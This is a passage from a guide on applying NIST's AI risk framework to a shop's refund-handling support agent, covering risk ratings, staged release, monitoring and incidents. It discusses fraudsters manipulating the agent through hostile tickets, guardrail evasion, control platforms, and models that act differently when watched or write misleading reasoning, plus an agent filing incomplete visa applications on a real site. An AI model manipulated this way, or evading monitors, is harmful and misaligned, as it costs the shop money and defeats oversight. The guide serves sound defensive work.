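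Ratings also depend on the formula. Dutta and Moharir scored their 13 agents a second time with different weights. The two rankings were fairly similar (correlation 0.73), but only six of the 13 agents (46%) got the same label both times. Dutta and Moharir conclude that their score can help decide which agents to look at first but shouldn't serve as a certificate. The same limit is sensible for the other methods.

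There are no comparable tests for TrustX or AURA. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring is subjective, but don't report testing whether two assessors would agree. Satta Chiris and Mishra illustrate their method with one invented case and don't compare its scores with incidents or losses.

*AgentStripes* (2026), which grades agents by their maturity, at least makes testable predictions. One is that agents with better scores will fail less often when testers introduce faults in tools and networks. Another is that agents denied a higher grade because they miss a safety requirement will commit more violations under attack than agents with the same score that meet it. The paper leaves these predictions to be tested in a later study. Even good results would cover only failures in tests, so an organisation would still need incident records to find out whether the scores predict real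 losses.

Until such evidence exists, the shop can at least check whether its own assessors agree. Two people can rate the agent separately and then compare their ratings. If one chooses low and the other high, the team should find out what each assumed, because settling on a medium rating would hide the disagreement.

### Repairing the rating

The shop can keep its grid, but it should add minimum ratings, ranges and a separate score for the evidence.

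A minimum rating applies whenever the agent has a certain power, however unlikely the team thinks misuse is. The shop might use these:

| The agent can, without approval | Minimum residual rating |
|---|---|
| Make a change to more than 100 accounts that the shop can't fully undo | High |
| Spend more than $1,000 on one ticket | High |
| Show one customer another customer's personal data | Medium |

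The full-access design would then rate high, even if the team argued that a bulk change was unlikely. To lower the rating, the team would have to remove the agent's ability to make bulk changes, for example by enforcing a limit of one account per ticket in the database. Restoring the accounts from a backup might also be enough, but only if the shop had rehearsed it and no parcels had gone to the wrong addresses in the meantime.

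Ignoring likelihood makes sense here because the team can't measure it well enough. At $1 million per bulk change and 20 attempts a month, the expected loss would match the high-limit design's $5,000 a month if one attempt in 4,000 succeeded. To rule out a rate that high, the team would need to run about 12,000 hostile test tickets without a failure, but it ran 300.

*AgentStripes* offers some evidence that fixed requirements make ratings more stable. The researchers varied the scoring settings for 30 agent projects. Typically, nine projects changed level when the level depended on the score alone, but at most one did when safety requirements also capped the level. However, a requirement that limits nearly every agent's level doesn't separate good agents from bad ones, and TrustX's Tier 3 has the same problem. The shop should therefore tie its minimum ratings to specific powers and amounts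 rather than to something as common as a third-party tool.

Ranges show how uncertain an estimate is. If the 5% success rate came from 5 successes in 100 independent tests, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 1.6% and 11.3%. The number of attempts is a guess, and the shop might think anything from 10 to 40 a month is realistic. Using the lowest values for both and then the highest gives an expected loss of about $800 to $23,000 a month for the high-limit design, and about $16 to $450 for the low-limit design.

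Those ranges also show where more testing would help. The low-limit design rates low across its whole range, so the team has little reason to refine the estimate. More testing would be more useful for full access, where the original rating of "unlikely" reflected only the most optimistic reading of the test. With 40 attempts a month and the 1% upper limit that 300 clean tests leave, the chance of at least one bulk change could be as high as 33%, and the expected loss could be as high as $400,000.

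The evidence score should stay separate from the risk rating. If the team raised the risk whenever evidence was weak, a manager couldn't tell a proven danger from an untested one, and the two need different responses. The shop could use three levels:

- **Strong:** the team tested the complete agent, and the whole range falls within one rating.
- **Partial:** the team tested the agent, but an important figure is a guess or the range covers more than one rating.
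- **Weak:** the rating rests mainly on assumptions, a supplier's claims or far too few tests.

With these additions, the three designs look like this:

| Design | Expected loss a month | Minimum rating | Final residual rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High limit | $800 to $23,000 | High (spending) | High | Partial |
| Low limit | $16 to $450 | None | Low | Partial |
| Full access | $16 to $400,450 | High (bulk changes) | High | Weak |

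The rating for the low-limit design rests on only partial evidence because the number of attempts is a guess, though no realistic number would change the rating. The rating covers only manipulated refunds. The agent could also misread the refund policy or give a customer bad advice, and each of those risks needs its own entry in the register.

The shop should give the whole agent the highest rating on any line. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends a similar rule for combining different scenarios, so that milder ones don't dilute the worst. It also has assessors log their reasoning for each level. The highest rating can't show that an agent has many moderate risks, so the shop should also report the number of lines at each level. It can also add up the expected losses in dollars, though it couldn't add up colours or ranks. A manager should decide separately whether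 to accept the remaining risk.

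## Deciding whether to deploy and on what conditions

Under MANAGE 1.1, the shop decides whether its support agent achieves its purpose and whether to deploy it. A low risk rating isn't enough to justify deployment, because the agent also has to be useful. An agent that never pays a wrong refund but hands 70% of its tickets to employees may be safe but not worth running.

In AGORA's copy, the framework's passage on trustworthiness also says that a broad set of interested parties should inform the decision. For the shop, these would include some customers and the support staff who deal with the agent's failures.

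### Comparing the agent with other options

The *Manage* section of NIST's Playbook warns that AI may not be the right solution for a given task and suggests considering manual and semi-automated methods. Under MANAGE 2.1, the organisation also takes into account the risk management resources it needs, which a business case can easily leave out.

Suppose the shop gets 2,000 refund requests a month and its staff cost $30 an hour. An employee needs six minutes to handle a request by hand, or two minutes to approve one that the agent has prepared. A plain web form with fixed rules could pay 40% of requests, such as those where the courier confirms that a parcel is lost. If the agent could pay refunds of up to $100 without approval, it would handle 90% of requests. Someone would also spend 35 hours a month checking its work.

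| Option | Staff time on refunds | Software | Checking the agent | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees handle everything | $6,000 | $0 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Web form pays 40%, employees handle the rest | $3,600 | $300 | $0 | $3,900 |
| Agent prepares refunds, employees approve all of them | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,050 | $4,050 |
| Agent pays up to $100, employees approve the rest | $200 | $1,000 | $1,050 | $2,250 |

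Adding $450 for manipulated refunds, the top of the estimated range, brings the last option to $2,700 a month. That is $1,200 cheaper than the form, a much smaller saving than the one over employees. The form also has no model for a fraudster to manipulate. The table leaves out the agent's other work, as well as false claims that employees or the form would pay, because the shop has never counted them. The shop could also combine the form and the agent, with the form paying the simplest refunds and the agent handling the rest.

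### Responding to each risk

MANAGE 1.3 lists four possible responses to a serious risk. The support agent could need all of them.

| Risk | Response | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A bulk change to customers' accounts | Avoid: remove the agent's ability to edit accounts | Employees have to merge duplicate accounts by hand |
| Large manipulated refunds | Mitigate: require approval above $100 | Bad requests that employees miss |
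| The scheduling company leaks addresses | Transfer: make the company pay the costs, by contract | Strangers still have the customers' addresses |
| Manipulated refunds of up to $100 | Accept | A loss of about $16 to $450 a month |

Transferring a risk shifts the financial cost to another party but does not reduce the harm. NIST suggests reviewing insurance policies, warranties and contracts before transferring a risk. The shop should check, for example, that its fraud insurance covers payments that software makes on its own.

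MANAGE 1.4 then calls for a record of the residual risks to later buyers of the system and to its end users. The shop's customers are end users, so the record has to include harms that cost the shop nothing, such as wrongly refusing a refund. The Playbook suggests marking which risks the organisation has accepted, transferred or only minimally reduced, and telling those downstream about them.

### Who should decide

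GOVERN 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about risk. The White House budget office, OMB, however, advises federal agencies in its memo M-25-21 to have trained officials accept the risk "at the lowest appropriate level", preferably those who answer for the results of the work. An organisation can follow both if its executives set the risk tolerance and say which ratings need their signature. At the shop, the head of customer service could sign for a low rating and the chief executive for a high one. Whoever signs must be free to refuse, and refusing is difficult for a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date.

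The builder shouldn't be the only assessor. MEASURE 1.3 calls for independent review, which NIST says can reduce internal biases and conflicts of interest. Even an honest builder has blind spots. A programmer who didn't think of hidden text in attachments while writing the agent will probably leave it out of the tests too. The builder should still take part, because nobody else knows where they took shortcuts.

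OMB requires a reviewer within the agency who took no part in development. The agency must pass that reviewer's comments to the person accepting the risk. A small organization could ask someone in finance to do the review, then attach the reviewer's unedited comments to the decision.

### The decision record

The framework has no form for the signed decision. A version for the support agent might look like this:

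| Entry | Support agent |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the low-limit design in stages, no further than acting with approval; reject the high-limit and full-access designs |
| Configuration | The exact model version, instructions, tools and credentials that the team tested |
| Permitted scope | Questions and refund requests about orders, deliveries and returns, from signed-in customers only |
| Authority limits | The account of the customer who wrote; refunds up to $100, each with approval; $500 a day in total |
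| Open risks | The number of fraud attempts is a guess; the supplier may change the model without notice |
| Stop conditions | A customer sees someone else's data; a refund goes out without approval; the model version changes |
| Who can stop it | Any support employee, by cancelling the payment credential |
| Independent reviewer | Doubts that staff will keep catching bad refunds; full comments attached |
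| Expiry date | 31 March 2027 |
| Signature | Head of customer service |

Each open risk needs an owner. Stop conditions should be events that an employee can recognise at once. A condition such as "stop if the risk becomes unacceptable" would leave people arguing during an incident about whether it had been met. The record names who can switch the system off because MANAGE 2.4 calls for that responsibility to be assigned.

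The record should also include the reasons for rejecting the other two designs, or a new team may propose them again. The Playbook recommends cataloguing failed designs for a similar purpose.

The expiry date prevents a decision about a small trial from becoming permanent by default. OMB requires a schedule for reassessment, which is weaker protection because an agent can keep running after somebody misses the date. The shop could make its payment credential expire on the same day as the decision, so that the agent can't pay after that unless a manager renews the credential. Some changes will require a new assessment before then.

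### Releasing the agent in stages

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend phased deployment, in which an agent gains access and autonomy gradually and loses them after failures. They don't set out stages or say how much evidence each one needs. The shop could use four stages for refunds:

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move up | Event that forces a step back |
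|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read-only | Finds the order and the relevant policy for an employee | No access to the wrong account in 3,000 lookups | It opens the wrong account, so the shop switches it off |
| 2. Proposing | Suggests a refund, which an employee enters | No more errors than employees make on the same tickets | Its suggestions break the policy more often than employees do |
| 3. Acting with approval | Submits a refund, which the payment system holds for an employee | Employees catch all of 60 planted bad refunds, and an audit of 600 real ones finds an error rate within the shop's limit | A refund goes out without approval |
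| 4. Acting within limits | Pays up to $100 alone and asks for approval above that | Does not apply | Manipulated refunds exceed $450 in a month |

The agent should receive only the credentials its stage requires. It has no payment credential at stage 2, so even a fully manipulated model can't pay anyone. It receives one at stage 3, where the shop depends on the software that holds each refund.

To judge stage 2 fairly, employees should decide a sample of tickets before they see the agent's suggestions. Otherwise they may just agree with the agent, and its errors will look like their own.

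The same problem can make stage 3 misleading. If employees approve everything without reading it, none of the agent's requests will be rejected and it will seem perfect, so the shop also plants 60 bad refunds. If the staff catch all 60, the shop can be 95% confident that their true miss rate is below about 5%. In the earlier test they missed 8 out of 20, so the agent would not have moved to the next stage.

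The evidence should be judged by the number of cases, since three months without incident prove little if the agent handled only a few refunds. But at full volume, stage 3 would overload the employees who approve refunds. If the agent received one ticket in ten, they would have about ten requests a day, and reaching 600 refunds would take about three months.

After a serious event, the agent should return to a stage where the same fault couldn't cause the same harm. For example, if it pays refunds without approval, it should return to stage 2, where it can't pay. The six agencies recommend automatic restrictions when an agent behaves unexpectedly, and controls that prevent it from moving into higher-risk work by itself. Software can therefore return the agent to an earlier stage, but only a person should advance it to a later one.

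### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The most disputed advice in the six agencies' guidance is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The agencies, whose countries form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, argue that security tools and standards for agents are immature, and that controls designed for human staff don't always work on software. Agents may also behave differently during a test than in deployment. The agencies say gaps in current testing methods can make "reliable validation of agent security and system architectures nearly impossible". They present the advice as temporary, until practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

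The case for wider use is that an organisation can limit the damage without trusting the model, as the shop would with its $100 cap. Employees also make mistakes, and a slow manual service is bad for customers. The guidance allows for higher-risk work, since it recommends human approval before any high-impact action. An organisation that followed the low-risk rule strictly would have few such actions to approve.

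The guidance doesn't define "low-risk", and much of the dispute is about whether a task's risk should be judged with its limits in place. If so, small capped refunds could qualify and $5,000 refunds could not. This is the more sensible reading, provided that the limits are outside the model and the team has tested them. However, a refund cap doesn't protect a home address, so it doesn't make the task "non-sensitive". The shop would be departing from the advice on that point, and its decision record should describe the access controls it relies on instead. The agencies' caution is much more persuasive for work such as medical advice, where the answer itself causes the harm and a spending cap wouldn't help.

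Many organisations have already gone further than the advice. The guidance opens by acknowledging that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Cybersecurity Dive, reporting on its release, described businesses racing to add AI tools to their work. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that, a month later, the president told national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The NSA, which co-wrote the guidance, is such an agency. These reports show a push towards wider use of AI, but they don't measure how many agents do high-risk work or how often they cause harm.

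Human approval may also be harder to sustain than is assumed in the case for wider use. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said staff reductions had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable", according to an October report (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). An organisation that can't staff its approval step should keep the agent at an earlier stage or reduce the agent's workload, because removing the step would take away a safeguard without reducing the risk.

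### The Australian government's standard

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) is more permissive about agents than the Australian Signals Directorate. In its standard for agents, which extends the government's technical standard for AI, the DTA expects agencies and industry to move from experiments to active use. It sees particular benefits in high-volume public services and asks for safeguards in proportion to how an agency uses agents.

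The standard has eight new statements, with 25 criteria in total, and applies an existing statement on decommissioning to agents. The last column gives the closest part of NIST's framework.

| Statement | Subject | Closest match in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| AGT.1 | Accountability and safeguards | GOVERN 2 |
| AGT.2 | What the agent remembers, for how long, and how to delete it | MEASURE 2.10, which covers privacy generally |
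| AGT.3 | Decision points, approvals and limits on planning | MAP 3.5 |
| AGT.4 | Routing tasks and data between agents | None |
| AGT.5 | Choosing agent types, models and technologies | MAP 2 and MAP 4 |
| AGT.6 | Evaluating agents and their interactions | MEASURE 2 |
| AGT.7 | Tools and the protocols for using them | MAP 4 |
| AGT.8 | Monitoring for drift and unusual behaviour | MEASURE 2.4 |
| Statement 41 | Kill switches, rollback and decommissioning | MANAGE 2.4 and GOVERN 1.7 |

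The standard is a more useful checklist for an agent than NIST's text because it explicitly covers memory and communication between agents. Seven of the 25 criteria concern decision points and approvals, more than any other subject. NIST's framework gives more help with deciding whether to deploy, including risk tolerance, residual risk and alternatives to AI.

The standard suggests "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which the agent runs by itself while people watch and step in when necessary. That corresponds to stage 4 for the support agent, so the shop would want the evidence from the earlier stages first. The standard also relies on logs of the agent's reasoning. The logs should record the agent's actions as well, because a model's written reasoning can mislead a reviewer.

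### When law or policy requires an assessment

| Rule | Who it applies to | Does it require an assessment before release? |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Yes, for high-impact uses |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Companies that use automated tools in important decisions about consumers | No; the state dropped the requirement in May 2026 |
| Texas HB 149 | Companies that do business or deploy AI in Texas | No, but following a recognised framework can support a defence |

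OMB issued memo M-25-21 in April 2025, replacing a Biden-era memo. Under it, AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. An agent that decides benefit claims would normally qualify, but one that gives out a park's opening hours would not. Before deploying AI for a high-impact use, a federal agency must test the system and complete a signed impact assessment, which compares the expected benefits with existing processes. Agencies had a year to document these practices, and must safely stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

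The practices don't bind the intelligence agencies. Small, short pilots are exempt if an agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and this exemption could cover the first stages of a release. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work, but must recertify the waiver every year.

In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised agencies on applying the memo to hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the office concluded that AI that helps evaluate job applicants usually isn't high-impact. It reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic supplies the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still escape the safeguards.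 He has the better argument unless the agency checks that its officials review the evidence, since people often approve what software recommends. The office also reminded agencies that a high-impact label "is not a prohibition on adoption".

The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and suppliers struggle to tell when in a purchase to do the assessment. An agency buying an AI agent would do well to start before it signs the contract, while it can still demand access for testing.

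Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have reached further into the private sector. Its requirements included annual impact assessments and risk programmes aligned with NIST's framework or ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, according to LawFuel. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* says the Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. On 14 May, the governor signed a law that repealed and replaced it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation.

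The law that replaced the Colorado AI Act covers decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, insurance and financial services. Companies must tell people when they use automated tools for these decisions, and EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes limited rights to correct errors and obtain human review. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it. An ordinary kettle refund probably falls outside the law, but the shop should check again if its agent starts deciding who can buy on credit.

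Texas's law, in force since 1 January 2026, bans certain uses of AI and gives companies a defence that refers to NIST's Generative AI Profile. Two law firms describe that defence differently. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* presents substantial compliance with the profile, or another recognised framework, as a defence in its own right. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* limits the defence to violations that the company discovers itself, for example through a risk review. The shop should plan for the narrower reading, under which adopting a framework might not be enough to protect it. It would need to keep reviewing the agent after release and save dated records of what it found.

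## Monitoring and reassessment after deployment

The support agent's risk rating can go out of date even if nobody changes the agent. If someone posted a new trick on a forum and manipulation attempts rose from 20 a month to 200, wrongful refunds would rise from an average of one a month to ten, even if the trick worked no better than the old ones.

Several parts of the framework apply once an agent is running. In AGORA's copy of the Core:

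- MEASURE 2.4 calls for monitoring the system and its components in production.
- MEASURE 3 calls for tracking risks over time, including unexpected ones (3.1) and ones that are hard to measure (3.2). Users also need a way to report problems and appeal outcomes (3.3).
- MANAGE 2.3 covers responding to a previously unknown risk and recovering from it.
- MANAGE 2.4 covers overriding the system or switching it off.
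- MANAGE 4 calls for a monitoring plan that includes appeals, incidents, changes and decommissioning (4.1), continual improvement (4.2), and telling affected people about incidents and errors (4.3).

NIST doesn't specify how often to check or how large a change must be to matter. The shop should decide both before release, as it does with its risk tolerance. It could easily neglect appeals, because wrongful refusals don't appear in its accounts.

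### What to log and measure

For each action, the log should record the ticket number, whom the agent was acting for, and the versions of the model, instructions and tools. It should also record what the agent requested, whether the software allowed, denied or held the request, who approved it, and what the payment system then did. Denied requests need the same detail as completed ones, because a log of payments alone would not show how often the payment system prevented a loss.

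Each measure is most useful when the team compares it with an assumption it made before release.

| Measure | Assumption before release | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Actions by type | One ticket in five leads to a refund | Refund requests rise to 30 per 100 tickets without a recall |
| Denied actions | The model rarely requests a forbidden action, and the payment system blocks it | Denials double, or stop altogether |
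| Overrides, where an employee rejects or changes a refund | Employees catch bad refunds | Employees reject almost nothing and approve planted bad refunds |
| Permission changes | The agent has the access that the team tested | Any difference between the live settings and the record |
| Near misses | The shop faces 10 to 40 manipulation attempts a month | More than 40 attempts, or a kind the team never tested |
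| Successful appeals | The agent rarely refuses a refund that the shop owes | Employees reverse more of its refusals |
| Mix of tickets | The test tickets resemble the real queue | Many tickets about a new product or in a new language |

The number of denied actions may fall because the model has stopped making forbidden requests or because the check has stopped working. To test the check, the shop can send the payment system one forbidden request a day, on one of the shop's own orders, and confirm that the system refuses and logs it. The count of near misses is a minimum because it leaves out attempts that nobody noticed.

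A change in the rate of a rare error takes a long time to detect. Suppose 2% of the agent's refunds are wrong and the rate doubles to 4%. While the agent handles only a tenth of the tickets, it submits about 50 refunds a week. An employee who audited all of them would expect to find one wrong refund a week before the change and two after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Over three months the expected totals would be 12 and 24, which would be hard to miss. Denied actions can reveal a change sooner if they far outnumber the wrong refunds that get through, as in the earlier test example.

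### Which changes reopen the assessment

The team rarely has to repeat the whole assessment after a change. The table shows which parts to revisit for each kind of change and which earlier results usually still hold.

| Change | What to redo | Part of the framework | What usually still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Tests of the model, instructions, memory and complete agent; likelihoods; the approval test | MAP 4, MEASURE 2 | Limits in the payment system |
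| New tool | Record of integrations; checks on the tool; analysis of its interactions; attacks that enter through it | MAP 4, MEASURE 2.7 | Direct tests of the other tools |
| Wider permission | Record of authority; severity; minimum rating; the decision | MAP 3, MAP 5, MANAGE 1 | The model's error rate on unchanged tasks |
| New user group | Scope; likely misuse; legal check; sample of test tickets; number of attempts | MAP 1, MAP 5, MEASURE 2.3 | Direct tests of the tools |
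| New agent in the chain | Passing of permissions; control structure; shared budget; shutdown test | MAP 4, MEASURE 2, MANAGE 2.4 | Tests of unchanged components alone |
| Incident | The control that failed; every rating that relied on it; the release stage | MANAGE 2.3, MANAGE 4 | Results that don't depend on that control |

The team should compare the agent with the version it last assessed. If the team compared it only with the previous week's version, ten separate increases of $10 could double the refund limit without any of them looking large enough to review. Software can make this comparison every day for the settings, instructions and version numbers. It can't detect when a supplier changes a model but keeps the same version number, so the shop also repeats its ticket test every week.

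### Working through a new model version

Suppose the supplier gives the shop 60 days' notice that it will withdraw the model version the team tested. The agent is at the stage where an employee approves every refund. The decision record lists a change of model version as a stop condition, so the shop can't simply switch to a new version.

The team leaves the old version running and puts the new one in the test environment. The payment system enforces the $100 limit whichever model makes the request, so the team doesn't have to retest the limit, only confirm that nobody has changed it.

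Next, the team runs both versions on the same 600 recent tickets. The old version gets 12 wrong and the new one gets 9 wrong. Both get the same 4 tickets wrong, so the new version has corrected 8 errors and introduced 5. That difference could easily be chance, so the team shouldn't report an improvement. It should read the 5 new errors closely, because one might be serious, such as offering a refund to a customer who reports an injury.

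Attacks written for one model can understate the weakness of another, so the team writes new hostile tickets instead of relying on the old ones. Of 100 new tickets, 8 succeed, compared with 5 before. The true rate could plausibly be between 3.5% and 15%. With 10 to 40 attempts a month and a loss of $100 per successful attack, the expected loss for an agent that pays small refunds on its own is now about $35 to $610 a month.

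The rating is still low, because no single refund can cost more than $100. But the new range goes above the $450 a month the shop had accepted as its maximum loss. A manager has to decide whether to accept the higher figure, keep employees approving every refund, or lower the limit. A limit of $70 would reduce the top of the range to about $420.

If the manager agrees to go ahead, the new version starts at the proposing stage, where it has no payment credential. When it moves up, the shop plants another 60 bad refunds, because staff who see fewer errors may stop looking for them. The manager then signs a new decision record that names the new version.

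The reassessment could take six weeks. If the supplier had given only 30 days' notice, employees would have had to answer the agent's tickets until the reassessment was finished. The shop should therefore negotiate a notice period longer than the reassessment takes.

### Gaps in monitoring practice

The shop can't look up a standard set of measures and thresholds. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March as AI 800-4, lists a lack of trusted guidelines among the main gaps. The report draws on three workshops NIST held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories, and the table gives one difficulty from each.

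| Category | Difficulty | For the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Correct answers to compare with are late, costly or missing | Nobody knows the right outcome of most tickets until an employee audits them |
| Operations | Logs are scattered across separate systems | The model's request and the payment are in different logs, so both need the ticket number |
| Human factors | Automatic surveys may reach only unhappy users | A survey can't show what share of customers got a wrong answer |
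| Security | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring | A clean log is weaker evidence than it looks |
| Compliance | Rules keep changing and differ between places | Someone has to check the law before the shop sells in another state |
| Large-scale impacts | Incident reports can miss small harms to thousands of people | Underpaying every refund by $2 might not lead to a single complaint |

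Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting human factors. That is plausible, but the difference could also reflect who attended.

Participants also asked who should monitor a system, who should fix the problems found, and what should trigger a new evaluation. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Rao and colleagues leave these questions open, and they don't estimate how common each problem is or test any remedies. Their report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it helps little in choosing a method. It would be sensible for the shop to reassess after any change listed in the reassessment table, and also on a fixed date in case a change goes unnoticed.

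Participants also raised Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. If the shop rewarded its team for having few denied actions, the easiest way to earn the reward would be to loosen the checks.

### NIST's mathematical argument for continuous updating

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof in support of continuous monitoring by Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist who also led the agency's 2025 catalogue of attacks. The proof appears in Vassilev (2025), *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, which a journal published in May 2026.

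Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev applies a later version of it, by Gregory Chaitin, to guardrails, the rules and filters that decide which prompts an AI system accepts. He treats guardrails as a checker, a program that confirms a statement only if it is true and has a valid proof. The argument runs as follows:

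1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a number *n*. Only finitely many computer programs have a length of *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Some forbidden prompts therefore need a program longer than *n* to produce them.
3. Suppose the checker could confirm this for a particular prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, and outputs the first prompt that the checker confirms.
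4. The search program has a fixed length, apart from the number *n* itself, which takes up only about log₂ *n* bits. If *n* is large enough, the whole program is shorter than *n*.
5. A program shorter than *n* would then output a prompt that no program so short can produce. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

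This version assumes prompts of any length and unlimited computing power. Vassilev gives another version for real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, but he points out that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test them all.

Vassilev concludes from this that some hostile prompts will get past any set of guardrails, but the formal result doesn't establish that on its own. It shows that the checker can't confirm a statement about how long a program must be to produce a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without knowing this. For example, a filter that rejected every prompt would let no attack through, yet the theorem would still apply to it.

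Vassilev's informal argument that language offers endless ways to disguise a request, and the results of Gray Swan's red-teaming contest, support his conclusion better than the proof does. Neither the proof nor the contest shows how often attacks on the shop's agent would succeed, how long it would take to find a successful attack, or whether that attack would lead to a refund. Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't provide a method for constructing attacks. The proof also doesn't weaken the $100 limit, because the payment system compares two numbers and no wording in a ticket can change the result.

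His practical advice is sound. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails against them, and limiting the damage when one succeeds, so that attacks cost more than attackers can afford. Suppose a fraudster spends $2,000 worth of effort finding a wording that gets a shop's agent to give her $100 refunds. She needs 20 refunds to break even, which takes at least four days under the shop's limit of $500 a day. If the shop reviews its logs daily and blocks the wording before then, she loses money. But if she copied the wording from an attack on another company's agent, it may have cost her almost nothing.

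Constant updating also conflicts with approving a fixed configuration, because every new rule changes the agent. After a short test for needless handovers, the shop could allow a rule that only blocks more requests. Any rule that loosens a limit should be checked against the reassessment table.

### Enforcing limits while the agent runs

A log review may find a bad refund only after the money has gone. Software that checks each action before it runs can prevent the refund, but not every policy works well as a runtime rule. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) proposes that a policy suits a runtime rule if the harm has to be prevented in advance, the software has access to the facts it needs, and applying the rule takes little judgement. It also helps if the mistake would be hard to undo and the log can show clearly what the rule did.

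Koch writes each rule with seven parts. For the shop's refund limit, they would be:

- who acts: the support agent
- the action: issuing a refund
- what it affects: the payment account
- the condition: the amount is over $100
- the decision: hold the refund for an employee
- the evidence: a record of who approved it and when
- the owner: the finance manager

"Treat customers fairly" would make a poor runtime rule because software can't decide what is fair in each case. Koch would leave such a goal to the agent's design, regular audits and human review.

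Koch demonstrates the method only on an invented purchasing agent and says the paper is not an empirical test. The paper cites tests of related safeguards, which had mixed results. In one, checks on each step reduced harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average. In another, leading models without special safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on the web. The shop should prefer a rule in ordinary code to a model's judgement wherever it can write one.

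Huang, Lambros and colleagues (2025), in *AAGATE*, describe a whole platform for controlling agents, organised around the framework's four functions. An action would pass through it like this:

1. The agent sends its request to a gateway, the only route to outside systems. The gateway checks the request against lists of allowed actions and limits on their frequency.
2. A second agent, running on a different model, reviews what the first one plans to do.
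3. Other software compares the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern and scores anything suspicious.
4. A controlling agent uses the score to choose a response, such as recording the event, alerting someone, or cutting off the agent's network access.

The gateway is the most useful part for the shop because it would provide one place to enforce limits and one log of every request. The scoring is less convincing because it uses AIVSS, whose averaging can hide a serious flaw. In one example, a software supply chain problem has a severity of 9.3 out of 10 but a final score of only 5.0. The platform's response is to track it, patch it and notify the owner. The shop would need a separate rule that severe problems always trigger a stronger response.

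The platform also uses a model to translate regulations into rules that software can enforce. By Koch's criteria, that would work for a spending limit but not for a duty to be fair, so a person should check every translated rule.

Huang and colleagues have released an open-source prototype and show screenshots of it, so such a platform can be built. They haven't shown that it makes an agent safer, because they report no measurements of how many attacks it stops, how often it blocks legitimate work, or how fast its "millisecond kill-switch" acts. Cutting an agent's network access also can't bring back a refund that has already gone out, despite their conclusion that the platform makes every action reversible.

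### Handling incidents

When something goes wrong, it may be unclear who has to act. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, and in November it published the findings as Internal Report 8621. NIST's summary of the report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as future work.

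Suppose the support agent sends one customer another customer's address. The recipient may be the only person who has noticed. The shop can stop the agent and has the log of its actions, but only the supplier knows whether other buyers have had the same problem. Without an agreement, the shop and the supplier may each expect the other to investigate. The contract should therefore set how quickly the supplier must respond, how long it keeps its records, and who warns other buyers.

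This case also shows a flaw in the shop's decision record, which lets any employee stop the agent by cancelling its payment credential. Cancelling that credential would stop refunds, but the agent could still open accounts and send replies. To meet MANAGE 2.4, employees need a switch that cancels all the agent's credentials. After using it, they should save the logs, tell both customers, and keep the agent off until the team has found and fixed the fault.

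NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its guidance on cybersecurity incidents, which it last revised in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from the workshop, describes separate recommendations for misuse and malfunctions, particularly those that threaten national security or public safety. An agent that misreads a refund policy is unlikely to be a priority, so the shop will still need its own procedure for ordinary errors.

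Government reporting requirements have so far focused on developers. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) reports that a White House task force said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. This followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website. The shop is a deployer, so it should first check its contracts and privacy law, which may require it to report a leaked address.

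### Retiring the agent

GOVERN 1.7 calls for procedures to phase out AI systems safely, without creating new risks. The framework doesn't set out the steps, but the shop could proceed in this order:

1. Stop sending the agent new tickets, and pass its open ones to employees.
2. Settle any work in progress, such as held refunds, courier bookings and tasks given to sub-agents.
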